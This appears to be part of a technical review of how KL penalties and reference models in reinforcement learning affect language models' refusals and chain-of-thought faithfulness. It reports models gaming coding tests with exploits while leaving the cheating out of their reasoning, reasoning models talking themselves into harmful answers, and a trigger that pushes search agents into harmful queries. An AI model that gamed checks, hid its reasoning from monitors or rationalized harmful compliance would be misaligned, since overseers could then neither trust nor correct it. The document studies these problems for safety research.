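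That prediction assumes that the KL penalty applies to the harmful request, but a maths-only run applies it only to maths prompts. Such a run can change refusals only by changing weights that the model uses for both refusals and maths answers. The theorem gives the best policy for each prompt separately, so it doesn't cover this spillover. It also doesn't cover β = 0, because the formula for $w$ divides by β.

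Cho and colleagues prove a second bound for cases where independence fails. The safety rate can change by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence of the best policy from the reference. Their appendix gives β as 0.0001 for the 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for the 32-billion-parameter one, so $e^{1/\beta}$ has 4,343 and 435 digits, respectively. At β = 0.001, a path that succeeds 91% of the time gets about 22,000 times the weight of one that succeeds 90% of the time. The best policy therefore puts nearly all its probability on the most reliable paths.

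If those paths had a combined probability $p$ under the reference, $\chi^2$ is about $1/p - 1$. In the earlier maths example, where the reference was right with probability 0.12, the bound is 2.7, which rules nothing out because a safety rate can't change by more than 1. The bound is informative only when $p$ is above one half, and even at $p = 0.9$ it allows a change of 33 percentage points.

### Six RLVR models and two supervised ones

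Cho and colleagues compared eight fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with the models they started from. Six were trained with RLVR, five on maths and one on programming. Three of the six were published models, and Cho and colleagues trained the other three with a published recipe and early stopping. The remaining two models, OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B, were trained with supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning.

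They tested every model on 1,418 prompts from five sets:

- 1,000 varied harmful prompts from BeaverTails
- 178 hate speech instructions
- 100 requests that raise physical safety concerns
- 100 harmful questions
- 40 prompts on controversial topics

Each prompt ended with an instruction to think step by step. One automatic judge scored the answers from 0 (safe) to 4 (most harmful), and another, the HarmBench classifier, labelled each one as harmful or not. Cho and colleagues analysed the paired differences between each fine-tuned model and its starting model.

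| Training | Change in harmfulness score (95% interval) | Change in harmful-answer rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR | −0.019 (−0.040 to 0.006) | −0.032 (−0.041 to −0.023) |
| Supervised | +0.828 (0.784 to 0.871) | +0.2475 (0.227 to 0.267) |

On these figures, RLVR made models slightly safer, while supervised training raised the rate of harmful answers by almost 25 percentage points. Cho and colleagues conclude that RLVR preserves safety. They tested only for an increase in harm, so the p-value of 1.000 for the RLVR rate reflects a fall in the average.

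### The average hides a rise in the instruct models

The RLVR average combines models that had safety training with models that didn't. The harmful-answer rates for each model, weighted by the number of prompts in each set, look quite different. (Averaging the changes in the table reproduces both of the published rate changes.)

| Starting model | Training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Change in points |
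|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | RLVR on maths, REINFORCE++ | 59.8% | 39.4% | −20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | RLVR on maths, GRPO | 59.8% | 51.0% | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | RLVR on maths, GRPO | 26.0% | 28.6% | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on code, GRPO | 14.5% | 15.2% | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on maths, GRPO | 14.5% | 16.9% | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR on maths, GRPO | 9.8% | 13.8% | +4.0 |
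| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, OpenThinker | 9.8% | 25.0% | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, s1.1 | 9.8% | 44.1% | +34.3 |

The whole improvement comes from the two runs that started from the maths base model, which gave harmful answers to 60% of the prompts before training. The other four RLVR models all got slightly worse. For the three instruct models, the rate of harmful answers rose by an average of 2.3 points, although the published average shows a fall. The rise is the relevant figure for someone starting from a safety-tuned model.

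Harmful answers rose most clearly on BeaverTails, the largest set, where the 32-billion-parameter instruct model went from 9.9% to 15.7%, with standard errors of 0.9 and 1.2 points. If the two rates are independent, the gap is nearly four standard errors, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain it. Scores from the severity judge also rose, from 1.09 to 1.35. The 7-billion-parameter instruct model trained on maths went from 14.3% to 17.1% harmful answers, but that gap is only about 1.7 standard errors and could be chance.

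The result for the model trained on code depends on the judge. Its BeaverTails rate barely changed, from 14.3% to 14.9%, but its average severity score fell from 1.45 to 1.20. Each row covers a single trained model, so the standard errors don't include variation between training runs.

The improvement in the maths base model may not reflect more refusals. The largest drop in harmful answers came from the REINFORCE++ run, whose score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, also fell from 63.6% to 57.8%. On BeaverTails, its harmful-answer rate fell from 62.6% to 38.0%, but its severity score barely changed, from 2.90 to 2.76. The HarmBench classifier counts only clearly and substantially harmful answers, so the model may have kept trying to comply but produced less usable answers.

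### How much the runs had learned

Cho and colleagues' comparison of RLVR with supervised training has another problem, which is that their instruct models learned very little from RLVR:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 91.4 | 77.2 | 10.0 |
| After RLVR on maths | 90.4 | 76.2 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 95.5 | 81.6 | 13.3 |
| After RLVR on maths | 95.6 | 82.2 | 16.7 |
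| After OpenThinker's supervised training | 95.6 | 93.2 | 60.0 |
| After s1.1's supervised training | 93.8 | 91.6 | 53.3 |

GSM8K consists of school word problems, which both instruct models could already do. After RLVR, the smaller model solved two more AIME problems out of 30 and the larger solved one more, while the supervised models solved at least 12 more. A policy that hardly changes on maths can be expected to change little on refusals too. A fair test would compare an RLVR run with a supervised run that reached the same AIME score, but Cho and colleagues don't have that comparison.

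This makes the 4-point rise in the larger model a little more worrying, because it came with almost no improvement in maths. A longer run that made the model much better at reasoning could reduce refusals further. The rise doesn't have to grow in step with the maths score, but these runs don't rule out a larger one.

Cho and colleagues didn't include a run with β = 0 either. Their main ablations compare GRPO with REINFORCE++, 7 billion parameters with 32 billion, and maths with code, while the appendix varies the sampling temperature and the prompt template. The larger instruct model had ten times the β of the smaller one and a larger rise in harmful answers, but because the models also differ in size, comparing them can't isolate the effect of β.

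Still, with β this small, the runs have almost no penalty. They are reasonable evidence that a short, lightly penalized run doesn't destroy an instruct model's refusals, but they provide little evidence that the penalty preserved them.

### Reasoning models that talk themselves out of refusing

Other studies report much larger losses. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested nine open reasoning models on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. The corresponding models without reasoning training gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests. The reasoning models did so for 60% to 95%, although their developers had trained them on harmless subjects such as maths and programming.

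The judge's low threshold for harm raises these rates. GPT-5 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and any score above 1 counted as harmful, even for a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail. But the gap between the two groups is too large for the threshold to explain.

Yong and Bach found that many of the models identified a request as harmful in their reasoning, then justified answering anyway. For example, a model would state that a request was illegal, then assume that the user was a researcher or was writing fiction, although nothing in the request suggested this. This pattern, which Yong and Bach call self-jailbreaking, accounted for 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. When asked directly whether the requests were safe, the models correctly classified them as unsafe 95% to 99% of the time.

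They also tested whether these rationalizations cause the harmful answers or merely come before them. They paused s1.1-7B's chain of thought at a rationalizing sentence and regenerated that sentence until it no longer made an excuse. Then they used the model's internal activations to measure how each version changed its inclination to comply and the perceived harm of the request. The original sentences raised the compliance measure by 3.1 and lowered the harm measure by 2.9, while the replacements barely changed either. Pushing the activations back towards "harmful" after a rationalization restored many refusals.

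This suggests that the usual idea of forgetting is incomplete. The model can still tell that a request is harmful, and sometimes starts out cautiously, but its chain of thought contains reasons to go ahead. A test that measures only whether the model knows what is harmful would miss the problem.

### Separating distillation from reinforcement learning

At first sight, Yong and Bach's results contradict Cho and colleagues', since their nine models include two labelled as trained with reinforcement learning only. The training histories remove much of the conflict:

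| Training | Models |
|---|---|
| Supervised only | Three s1.1 models and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | Phi-4-mini-reasoning |
| Listed as reinforcement learning only | Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning, UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL |
| Unknown | An rStar-Coder version of Qwen3-0.6B |

Nemotron belongs in the second row. According to a footnote, Nvidia started from a model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1. Yong and Bach compared Nemotron with the earlier Qwen instruct model, so the loss they measured includes any effect of the distillation.

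That leaves UniReason as the only case of reinforcement learning alone. Yong and Bach list its starting point just as Qwen3, a family Alibaba released as both base models and finished assistants. If UniReason was trained from the base model, comparing it with a finished assistant would measure missing safety training, not a loss of refusals. The UniReason result is a warning sign, but one model with an unclear starting point isn't enough to show that RLVR removes refusals.

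The evidence that supervised training on reasoning traces weakens refusals is much stronger. The s1.1 models were trained on only about 1,000 examples, and Yong and Bach found none of the common rationalizing phrases in them. Cho and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter version separately, with different prompts and judges, and also found a large loss.

Broad comparisons between finished models are less informative because they can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of distillation, or from how much safety training each developer did. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Li and colleagues that found a negative correlation between reasoning ability and safety across models. It also cites work on the reverse problem, a "safety tax", in which restoring refusals lowers reasoning scores.

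### What thinking adds at fixed weights

Part of the loss might come from the long reasoning itself, whatever training produced it. Qwen3 makes this possible to test because users can turn its thinking mode on or off without changing the weights. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, did this at four sizes and had a judge model label the final answers:

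| Qwen3 model | Unsafe answers, thinking off | Unsafe answers, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

Thinking made the answers less safe at every model size, by 1.7 to 9.1 points. Some responses never reached a final answer, so Latif and colleagues repeated the comparison using only prompts that had an answer both with and without thinking. The differences were similar, and they were statistically significant for the three smaller models.

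The effect is real but far smaller than the losses that Yong and Bach report. But Alibaba trained Qwen3 to work both with and without reasoning, so the result may not carry over to a model that has just learned to reason at length from maths problems alone. Anyone auditing a run should test the model in the same mode before and after training. Otherwise, some of the apparent effect of training may come from switching on the reasoning.

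### Olmo 3, trained without the penalty

Latif and colleagues also measured Olmo 3, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, removed the penalty and released checkpoints from each stage of training. *Instruct* and *Think* branch from the same 7-billion-parameter base model, and each went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The developer's report, *Olmo 3* (2025), says that removing the KL loss allows less restricted updates and didn't lead to over-optimization or unstable training.

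| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised training | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised training | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Between supervised training and the final model, the Think branch's unsafe rate hardly changed, falling by 1.3 points on one test and rising by 1.5 on the other. The Instruct branch's unsafe rate on AILuminate doubled. These figures combine two stages, DPO and then reinforcement learning. DPO, whose loss includes a reference model, weakened refusals, raising the unsafe rate in both branches. The reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, and it partly reversed that increase on SORRY-Bench.

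DPO also lowered safety scores in the previous generation of models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the average safety score was lower after DPO than after supervised training at all four model sizes, by 0.9 to 4.0 points. An auditor who compares only the first and last checkpoints could easily attribute this damage to reinforcement learning.

Olmo 3's reinforcement learning prompts cover instruction following and general chat as well as maths, which may keep the policy closer to the way it answers ordinary users. The result shows that a run without a KL penalty (β = 0) can leave refusals largely intact when the training mixture is broad, but it can't show how the same run would have turned out with the penalty.

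The choice of prompts made a large difference in a separate set of Olmo 3 models, called RL-Zero, which skipped supervised training and DPO and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning:

| RL-Zero training set | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|
| Instruction following | 10.3% |
| Mixture | 20.2% |
| Code | 25.7% |
| Maths | 35.1% |
| General | 55.7% |

Instruction-following training lowered the rate by almost 29 points from the base model's 39.0%, and general training raised it by almost 17. Maths training lowered it slightly on this test but raised it on AILuminate, from 35.4% to 39.2%. These models had no trained refusals to lose, and their training differed in the reward as well as the prompts. Even so, the 45-point gap between instruction-following and general training is a good reason to look at the training data before adjusting β.

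### Refusals that survive until the model can search

An ordinary refusal test can also miss damage. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) used PPO and GRPO to train instruct models to answer factual questions with a search engine. The models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a 3-billion-parameter Llama. The reward depended mostly on matching the known answer. All the main runs kept a KL penalty, with β = 0.001.

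On plain harmful requests, the trained models refused about as firmly as the instruct models. Average refusal scores differed by less than one point on a 100-point scale in both the Qwen and Llama families. The Qwen models often turned a harmful request into a harmless search, such as one for the legal consequences of a crime.

Yang and colleagues then used a simple trigger that made the model search before it could refuse. The trigger also made the original instruct models less safe, but the trained models' safety fell further, and they often made several harmful searches in a row. Refusal scores dropped by up to 23.8%, answer safety by up to 31.8%, and the safety of the search queries by up to 69.6%. Even without a trigger, the trained Llama model with web search sent harmful queries in 57.1% of cases.

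Over 200 training steps, question-answering accuracy rose while the safety of triggered searches fell. The likely cause is the reward. Queries that closely match the question tend to find the answer, so training favours them, but a query that closely matches a harmful request is itself harmful.

Each configuration had one training run, but the pattern appeared across 16 configurations. GRPO did more damage than PPO on average. A penalty of this common size didn't prevent the harm, but the study has no run with β = 0, so it can't show whether the penalty reduced it. The penalty applied to the factual questions in the training set, where the reward encouraged close-matching queries.

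A narrower penalty worked much better. Yang and colleagues compared the instruct model's internal activations on harmful and safe searches and found a direction that separated them. They then reduced the reward whenever a search query moved towards the harmful side. This restored search safety to the instruct models' level, with little effect on accuracy and about 0.3% more computation. Training needed no harmful requests, because some ordinary queries fell slightly on the harmful side. A penalty on a random direction had no effect. They tested the method only against the trigger they had used to find the problem, so they don't know how well it would resist attacks aimed at the penalty itself.

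Some of the risk comes from having a search tool at all. *SafeSearch* (2025) found that search agents produced harmful output up to twice as often as the underlying language models, and that calling the search engine was strongly associated with harm. It also found that reinforcement learning aimed only at usefulness made the agents more effective but less safe. A developer who adds tools during training should therefore test refusals with the tools available, both before and after training.

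### What is known about β itself

Chen and colleagues' comparison of GRPO with and without the KL penalty is still the closest thing to a direct test. They found similar forgetting in most cases but don't report refusals separately.

The strength of the KL penalty during safety training may also matter. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) varies β at this stage. Lowering β let the policy move further from its reference and, up to a limit, made the model safer after later fine-tuning. One possible reason is that a strong penalty keeps refusals close to the original model's behaviour, which makes them easier to undo. β can be set separately for maths training, so a developer could sensibly use a weak penalty while teaching refusals and a stronger one afterwards to protect them.

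The effect of β may also be too small for most of these studies to detect. Suppose RLVR without a penalty raises harmful answers from 9.8% to 13.8%, as in Cho and colleagues' larger model, and a penalty would halve that rise. By the earlier sample-size formula, distinguishing 13.8% from 11.8% would take about 4,400 requests for each model. Cho and colleagues used 1,418, which is more than most. A paired test would need fewer requests, but it would still need several training runs at each β, because chance differences between runs could be as large as the effect.

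### A small amount of safety data

Adding safety examples can restore most of the lost refusals, whatever the effect of β. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from its original instruct model, adding 50 examples of reasoning about harmful requests to the roughly 1,000 reasoning examples. The share of harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss in maths or science scores. For a similar Llama model, it fell from 81.7% to 8.1%.

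The repair worked less well against disguised harmful requests. On WildJailbreak, a set of such requests, the two models still gave harmful answers 19.7% and 24.6% of the time, down from more than 90%. Using the full set of 1,000 safety examples hardly helped, probably because it contained only plain requests.

Models can also write this data themselves. For the THINKSAFE method, Lee and colleagues told Qwen3 models that certain prompts were harmful and should be refused, kept the responses that a safety classifier accepted, and fine-tuned the models on them along with ordinary responses. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, harmful responses fell from 36.1% to 9.6% on StrongREJECT and from 52.7% to 28.7% on HarmBench, while the average reasoning score fell only from 64.9% to 64.4%. Training the same model to refuse without reasoning reduced harmful responses on StrongREJECT further, to 5.8%,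 but the model then refused 61.6% of harmless requests that looked harmful.

These repairs used supervised training on small models, so they don't show how safety examples would work inside an RLVR run. They cover harmful requests, which a maths-only run leaves out, but about 37% of the safe answers from Yong and Bach's repaired model still followed a chain of thought that contained a rationalization for helping.

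## What a retained penalty does to written reasoning

A KL penalty applies to every token the policy writes, including its chain of thought. It therefore rewards reasoning that resembles the reference model's, even when the policy has learned to do something the reference would not. In experiments at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), models trained with the penalty learned to cheat on coding tests and often left the cheating out of their reasoning.

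Developers read the chain of thought to catch behaviour that the answer alone doesn't reveal. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this opportunity new and fragile. The usual argument for the penalty is that it keeps the reasoning readable, but a readable chain of thought can still leave out what developers need to see.

### A hidden reward on each token

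The reverse KL over a whole response is the average, over the policy's own samples, of a sum with one term per token. For a given policy, subtracting β times that sum is equivalent on average to giving each token $y_t$ an extra reward:

$$r_t = \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The first term favours tokens to which the reference model assigns high probability, and the second favours variety. Neither term depends on whether a token is part of the reasoning or the answer.

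Suppose that at some point in its reasoning the policy writes "I can get round these tests" half the time, while the reference would do so once in 10,000 times. The sentence then costs log(0.5/0.0001) = 8.5 nats, or 0.17 of reward at β = 0.02. A sentence that the reference would write just as often as the policy costs nothing. (GRPO's usual KL estimate has a somewhat different gradient, as Shah and colleagues showed, but it also pulls each token's probabilities towards the reference's.)

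In *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness*, AISI researchers Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe a retained KL penalty as an implicit reward on the chain of thought. They use a framework from Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind that splits the total reward into a part for the output and a part for the reasoning. The two parts conflict if the text that earns the reasoning reward can't describe the computation that earns the output reward. The framework predicts that the reasoning will then stop reflecting what the model does. Golechha and colleagues add that a KL penalty can create this conflict even if nobody designed a reward for the reasoning.

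### Coding tasks with exploitable tests

The AISI experiments began as an attempt to replicate, with open models, Anthropic's earlier work on models that learn to cheat during training. Golechha and colleagues gave each model coding problems that it could solve less than 2% of the time. Throughout the experiments, the same three exploits could make the tests pass without a real solution. The researchers described these exploits in the system prompt and asked the model not to use them. They rewarded the model for passing the tests, with a further reward for putting its reasoning inside the right tags.

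Golechha and colleagues trained models on the DAPO objective, with and without an added KL penalty. The models could rarely earn the reward honestly, so they learned to cheat. Another language model judged whether the reasoning matched the output. Golechha and colleagues call reasoning unfaithful when it doesn't match, for example when the reasoning describes an honest solution but the model then submits an exploit.

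Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo-3-32B with and without the KL penalty, using three random seeds and changing nothing else. In all three, the models trained with the penalty reasoned less faithfully, while those trained without it usually described the exploit before using it. Qwen-2.5-32B was often unfaithful even without the penalty, and adding the penalty raised its rate of unfaithful reasoning to nearly 100%. They suggest that Qwen's earlier training on correct solutions to similar problems may explain its high rate without the penalty.

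With three Olmo seeds, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The Qwen comparison is weaker because it has one run of each kind and less room for the rate to rise. Both results also depend on the judge, and Golechha and colleagues don't report checking its labels against human ones. Reasoning that mentions an exploit only indirectly can be hard to judge.

A model's previous training may also change the outcome. Golechha and colleagues reread responses from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight models, and found that the models had learned to write two stretches of reasoning in a row and to describe the exploit in only one. They attribute this to OpenAI's earlier reinforcement learning.

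### Why leaving the exploit out can pay

At β = 0.02, the KL term made up only about 2 to 3% of the total loss. A term this small can still affect whether the model mentions an exploit in its reasoning, because the exploit earns the same main reward either way. Golechha and colleagues cite work by Vassoyan and colleagues in which a KL contribution of about 1% of the loss was enough to restrict a model's exploration.

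A commenter on their post explained the result by adding the penalty on the reasoning to the penalty on the code that follows it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that reasoning which hides the exploit is 5 nats from the reference, and reasoning which describes it is 45 nats away. Suppose also that the code is 30 nats away after reasoning that hides the exploit, compared with 10 after an open description, because the reference would normally follow an honest plan with honest code. A successful exploit gets a reward of 4, as in the AISI runs.

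| Penalty, with β = 0.02 | Net reward if the reasoning hides the exploit | Net reward if it describes the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| KL on all tokens | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| KL on code only | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| KL on all tokens, and 0.5 off for unfaithful reasoning | 2.8 | 2.9 |

When the KL penalty applies to all tokens, hiding the exploit earns 0.4 more reward. The penalty can have this effect without referring to cheating, as long as the reference model is unlikely to write about cheating, which is probably true of a model prompted not to cheat.

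One measurement from the AISI runs fits this explanation. KL divergence on reasoning tokens was much lower when a model's reasoning was unfaithful than when an added reward kept it faithful. This doesn't establish the whole mechanism, and Golechha and colleagues say a clean account would need more experiments.

### The conditions for hidden exploits

Golechha and colleagues set out when they expect the penalty to have this effect:

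| Is there an exploit? | Can the model find it without written reasoning? | Is there a KL penalty? | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | Honest attempts, with reasoning that reflects them |
| Yes | No | Either | Exploits that the reasoning describes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Exploits that the reasoning leaves out |
| Yes | Yes | No | Exploits that the reasoning describes by default, though this could drift |

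If a model has to work out an exploit in writing, the main reward reinforces that writing and should outweigh the KL penalty. Golechha and colleagues cite Emmons and colleagues (2025), who found that models had more trouble evading monitors when the task required them to reason. The AISI runs didn't test this case, because the system prompt told the models about the exploits. Golechha and colleagues also allow that a strong enough penalty might suppress reasoning even when it is useful.

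In a test of whether models could find exploits unaided, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini had to answer several sets of tasks with known exploits, without reasoning first. The models could almost always come up with the exploits. Safety training would normally stop such models from using the exploits, but the test shows that they can find them.

That ability is likely to grow. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models get better at working without written reasoning as their base models get better at predicting text. Some architectural changes had the same effect. The researchers also found that reinforcement learning can make a model better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. They consider both abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor,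 but expect monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that, in AISI's own pre-release testing, several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

The exploits in the AISI runs came from Anthropic's production training environments, so exploits also occur in real training. But these were easy to use and worked on every problem, so a developer who filters its tasks carefully might remove exploits of this kind.

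### Removing the pressure, or opposing it

Golechha and colleagues tried applying the penalty only to the output code. This roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning but didn't eliminate it.

The invented example predicts a better result than the runs showed, because when the KL penalty applies only to code, describing the exploit gets more reward than hiding it. The commenter who proposed the explanation acknowledged this gap. One possible reason is that the same weights produce the code and the reasoning, so restraining one also restrains the other. A model may also settle into hiding an exploit before it has tried describing it often enough to learn that describing it gets more reward. These runs did not test either possibility directly.

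In their other remedy, they kept the KL penalty on all tokens and subtracted 0.5 from the reward when the judge found the reasoning unfaithful. The models kept cheating, but their reasoning now described it. This is encouraging because the deduction is small compared with the reward of 4 for a successful exploit. But the same judge supplied the deduction and measured the result, and a model can learn to satisfy a particular judge without becoming more open in general, a concern Golechha and colleagues raise themselves. A second judge, or people reading a sample of responses, would make the result more convincing.

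Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a remedy that needs no judge. They add a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for having high mutual information with the model's output, which roughly means that reading the reasoning helps someone predict the output. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors because of compression, training against a monitor, or fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Monitoring improved in all three, but a KL penalty hadn't caused any of these problems, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on the AISI models.

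### Open reasoning and wider misalignment

The models that described their exploits had a significantly higher rate of misaligned behaviour on other safety tests than the models that hid theirs. This was true both of models trained without the penalty and of those trained with both the penalty and the deduction for unfaithful reasoning.

Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons about cheating as it learns to cheat may absorb the behaviour more deeply, and so carry it into other situations, while a model that learns the exploits with little reasoning may only memorize them. If so, there is a trade-off between keeping reasoning that people can monitor and limiting the spread of bad behaviour.

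Another explanation is that the models with hidden exploits had drifted less from the reference. The models trained with the deduction also had a KL penalty, which seems to count against this explanation. But their reasoning diverged more from the reference, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of open reasoning and drift.

The model trained with an ordinary KL penalty would look better on two common checks of a finished run, because its reasoning contains fewer mentions of cheating and it does better on the other safety tests. But it still exploits the coding tests, so an evaluator has to examine the submitted code as well as the reasoning, ideally with hidden tests that the exploits can't pass.

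### Readability and language mixing

With β = 0 and a reward only for the final answer, the chain of thought can drift into a form that people can't read. Golechha and colleagues name this as a risk of dropping the KL penalty, and it is the best argument for keeping the penalty on the chain of thought. The reference model writes ordinary language, so penalizing divergence from it should help keep the reasoning readable.

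DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with a KL penalty, yet it is the best-known case of reasoning that became hard to read. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's reasoning was often hard to follow and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one response. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the base model's training on several languages.

A small penalty does little to stop a model from switching languages. Suppose the policy switches from English to Chinese at some point with probability 0.5, and the reference would do so with probability 0.01. The switch adds log(0.5/0.01) = 3.9 nats to the penalty term, which lowers the reward by about 0.004 at DeepSeek's β of 0.001. After that, the reference is also likely to continue in Chinese, so the following sentences add almost nothing to the penalty. DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the current policy every 400 steps, so any language mixing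 the policy had already learned became part of the new reference.

R1-Zero shows that a weak KL penalty with a moving reference doesn't guarantee readable reasoning. We can't tell from it how a stronger penalty with a fixed reference would have affected readability, or whether the language mixing would have been worse with no penalty (β = 0).

To address the problem directly in the final R1 model, DeepSeek first fine-tuned it on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. Then, during reinforcement learning, it added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. A response with half its words in the wrong language lost 0.5 in reward, more than a hundred times the penalty for the switch in the example above. In DeepSeek's ablation, the language reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because it made the reasoning easier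 for people to read.

The language reward also puts pressure on the chain of thought, but it probably does less harm than a KL penalty of similar strength. A model can describe an exploit as fully in English as in a mixture of languages, so, in Kaufmann and colleagues' terms, the language reward doesn't conflict with the reward for the output.

Reasoning can become harder to read without switching languages. One OpenAI model left out common words such as "the" and "is", which made its reasoning clipped but still mostly coherent. We can't tell from public information about that model whether a KL penalty would have prevented this. A monitor can at least tell that something has changed when reasoning becomes unreadable, but the AISI models' reasoning could look like an ordinary attempt at the problem.

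### When a penalty targets the reasoning directly

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case of explicit pressure on a model's reasoning. During a small training run that was not part of any production model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcut-taking to the model's chain of thought. The report covers the effects in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

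During training, features of the solutions that suggested cheating became 26% more common, while words about cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning. The share of exploits that the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If exploits also grew by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned exploits would have risen from about 11 to 46 and mentioned ones fallen from about 89 to 80, so most of the change would be new cheating that the model didn't mention in its reasoning.

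In a comparable run, after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the decline. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

The Google and AISI results agree in direction, although the penalties worked differently. Google's penalty discouraged shortcuts and also affected the text that mentioned them. A KL penalty discourages mentions of cheating only because the reference model would be unlikely to write them.

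OpenAI and Anthropic have also graded reasoning by accident. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI reports that language models used as graders could see the chain of thought in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It expects that enough pressure of this kind would cause damage.

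In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the safety research group Redwood Research assessed OpenAI's evidence and mostly agreed with it. But it pointed out that because frontier training runs are so large, an effect too weak to measure in a grader could still change the policy. The affected grader scored only 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's responses. Anthropic's training exposed the reasoning of three Claude models in 8% of episodes. A KL penalty is less specific than a grader, but it normally applies to every response.

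Redwood Research also warns against focusing only on direct training of the reasoning. Rewards on outputs can spill over into the chain of thought, and training on an earlier model's outputs can pass on its habits. Such spillover might partly explain why limiting the KL penalty to code didn't fully restore faithful reasoning in the AISI runs.

### What developers disclose

It is hard to say how often the AISI result applies to leading models, because most of their developers don't publish their training objectives. Golechha and colleagues note that the published objectives for DeepSeek and Kimi include a reverse KL penalty or an equivalent per-token term. The AISI runs used β = 0.02, 20 times the value in *DeepSeek-R1*, and a weaker penalty might have little effect on faithfulness. Leading models might also start out more faithful than Olmo and Qwen, particularly if their developers train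 for it.

Other common settings can also put pressure on reasoning. Golechha and colleagues list length penalties, per-token rewards for variety, and on-policy distillation, which trains a student model on its own text. They think most of these are less likely than a KL penalty to push behaviour in a particular direction. DeepSeek's safety reward for R1 was more direct, since it scored the entire response, including the reasoning. Its helpfulness reward scored only the final summary, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere with the reasoning as little as possible.

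Golechha and colleagues argue that a company that claims not to optimize the chain of thought should also report any implicit rewards on it. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded chains of thought by using an automated system that scans training runs for such grading. A scan for graders that can read the reasoning could miss a KL penalty, which changes the reasoning without a grader.

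## Resetting the reference model during training

In a long training run, the penalty against a fixed reference rises as the policy moves away from it, even when the changes are useful. A developer can keep the penalty and still let the policy move by periodically replacing the reference with a copy of the current policy. DeepSeek and Nvidia both trained reasoning models this way. After a reset, however, the penalty measures distance from that copy instead of from the safety-tuned model. If the policy had already lost some refusals by then, the penalty keeps it close to that weakened state.

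### The procedure

Nvidia calls its version a hard reset. It has five steps:

1. Train with a KL penalty against the current reference.
2. Watch the scores on held-out problems and the KL divergence. Pause if the scores fall or stop improving, or if the divergence suddenly jumps.
3. Copy the policy's weights into the reference, which brings the divergence to zero.
4. Reinitialize the optimizer. It keeps running averages of past gradients, and those still include the pull towards the old reference.
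5. Continue training.

Researchers usually reset the reference model because the KL penalty has come to dominate the loss. As the policy learns what it can from the training problems, the reward gradient shrinks, while the penalty's pull towards the reference grows as the policy moves away from it. At the optimum, the two cancel and learning stops.

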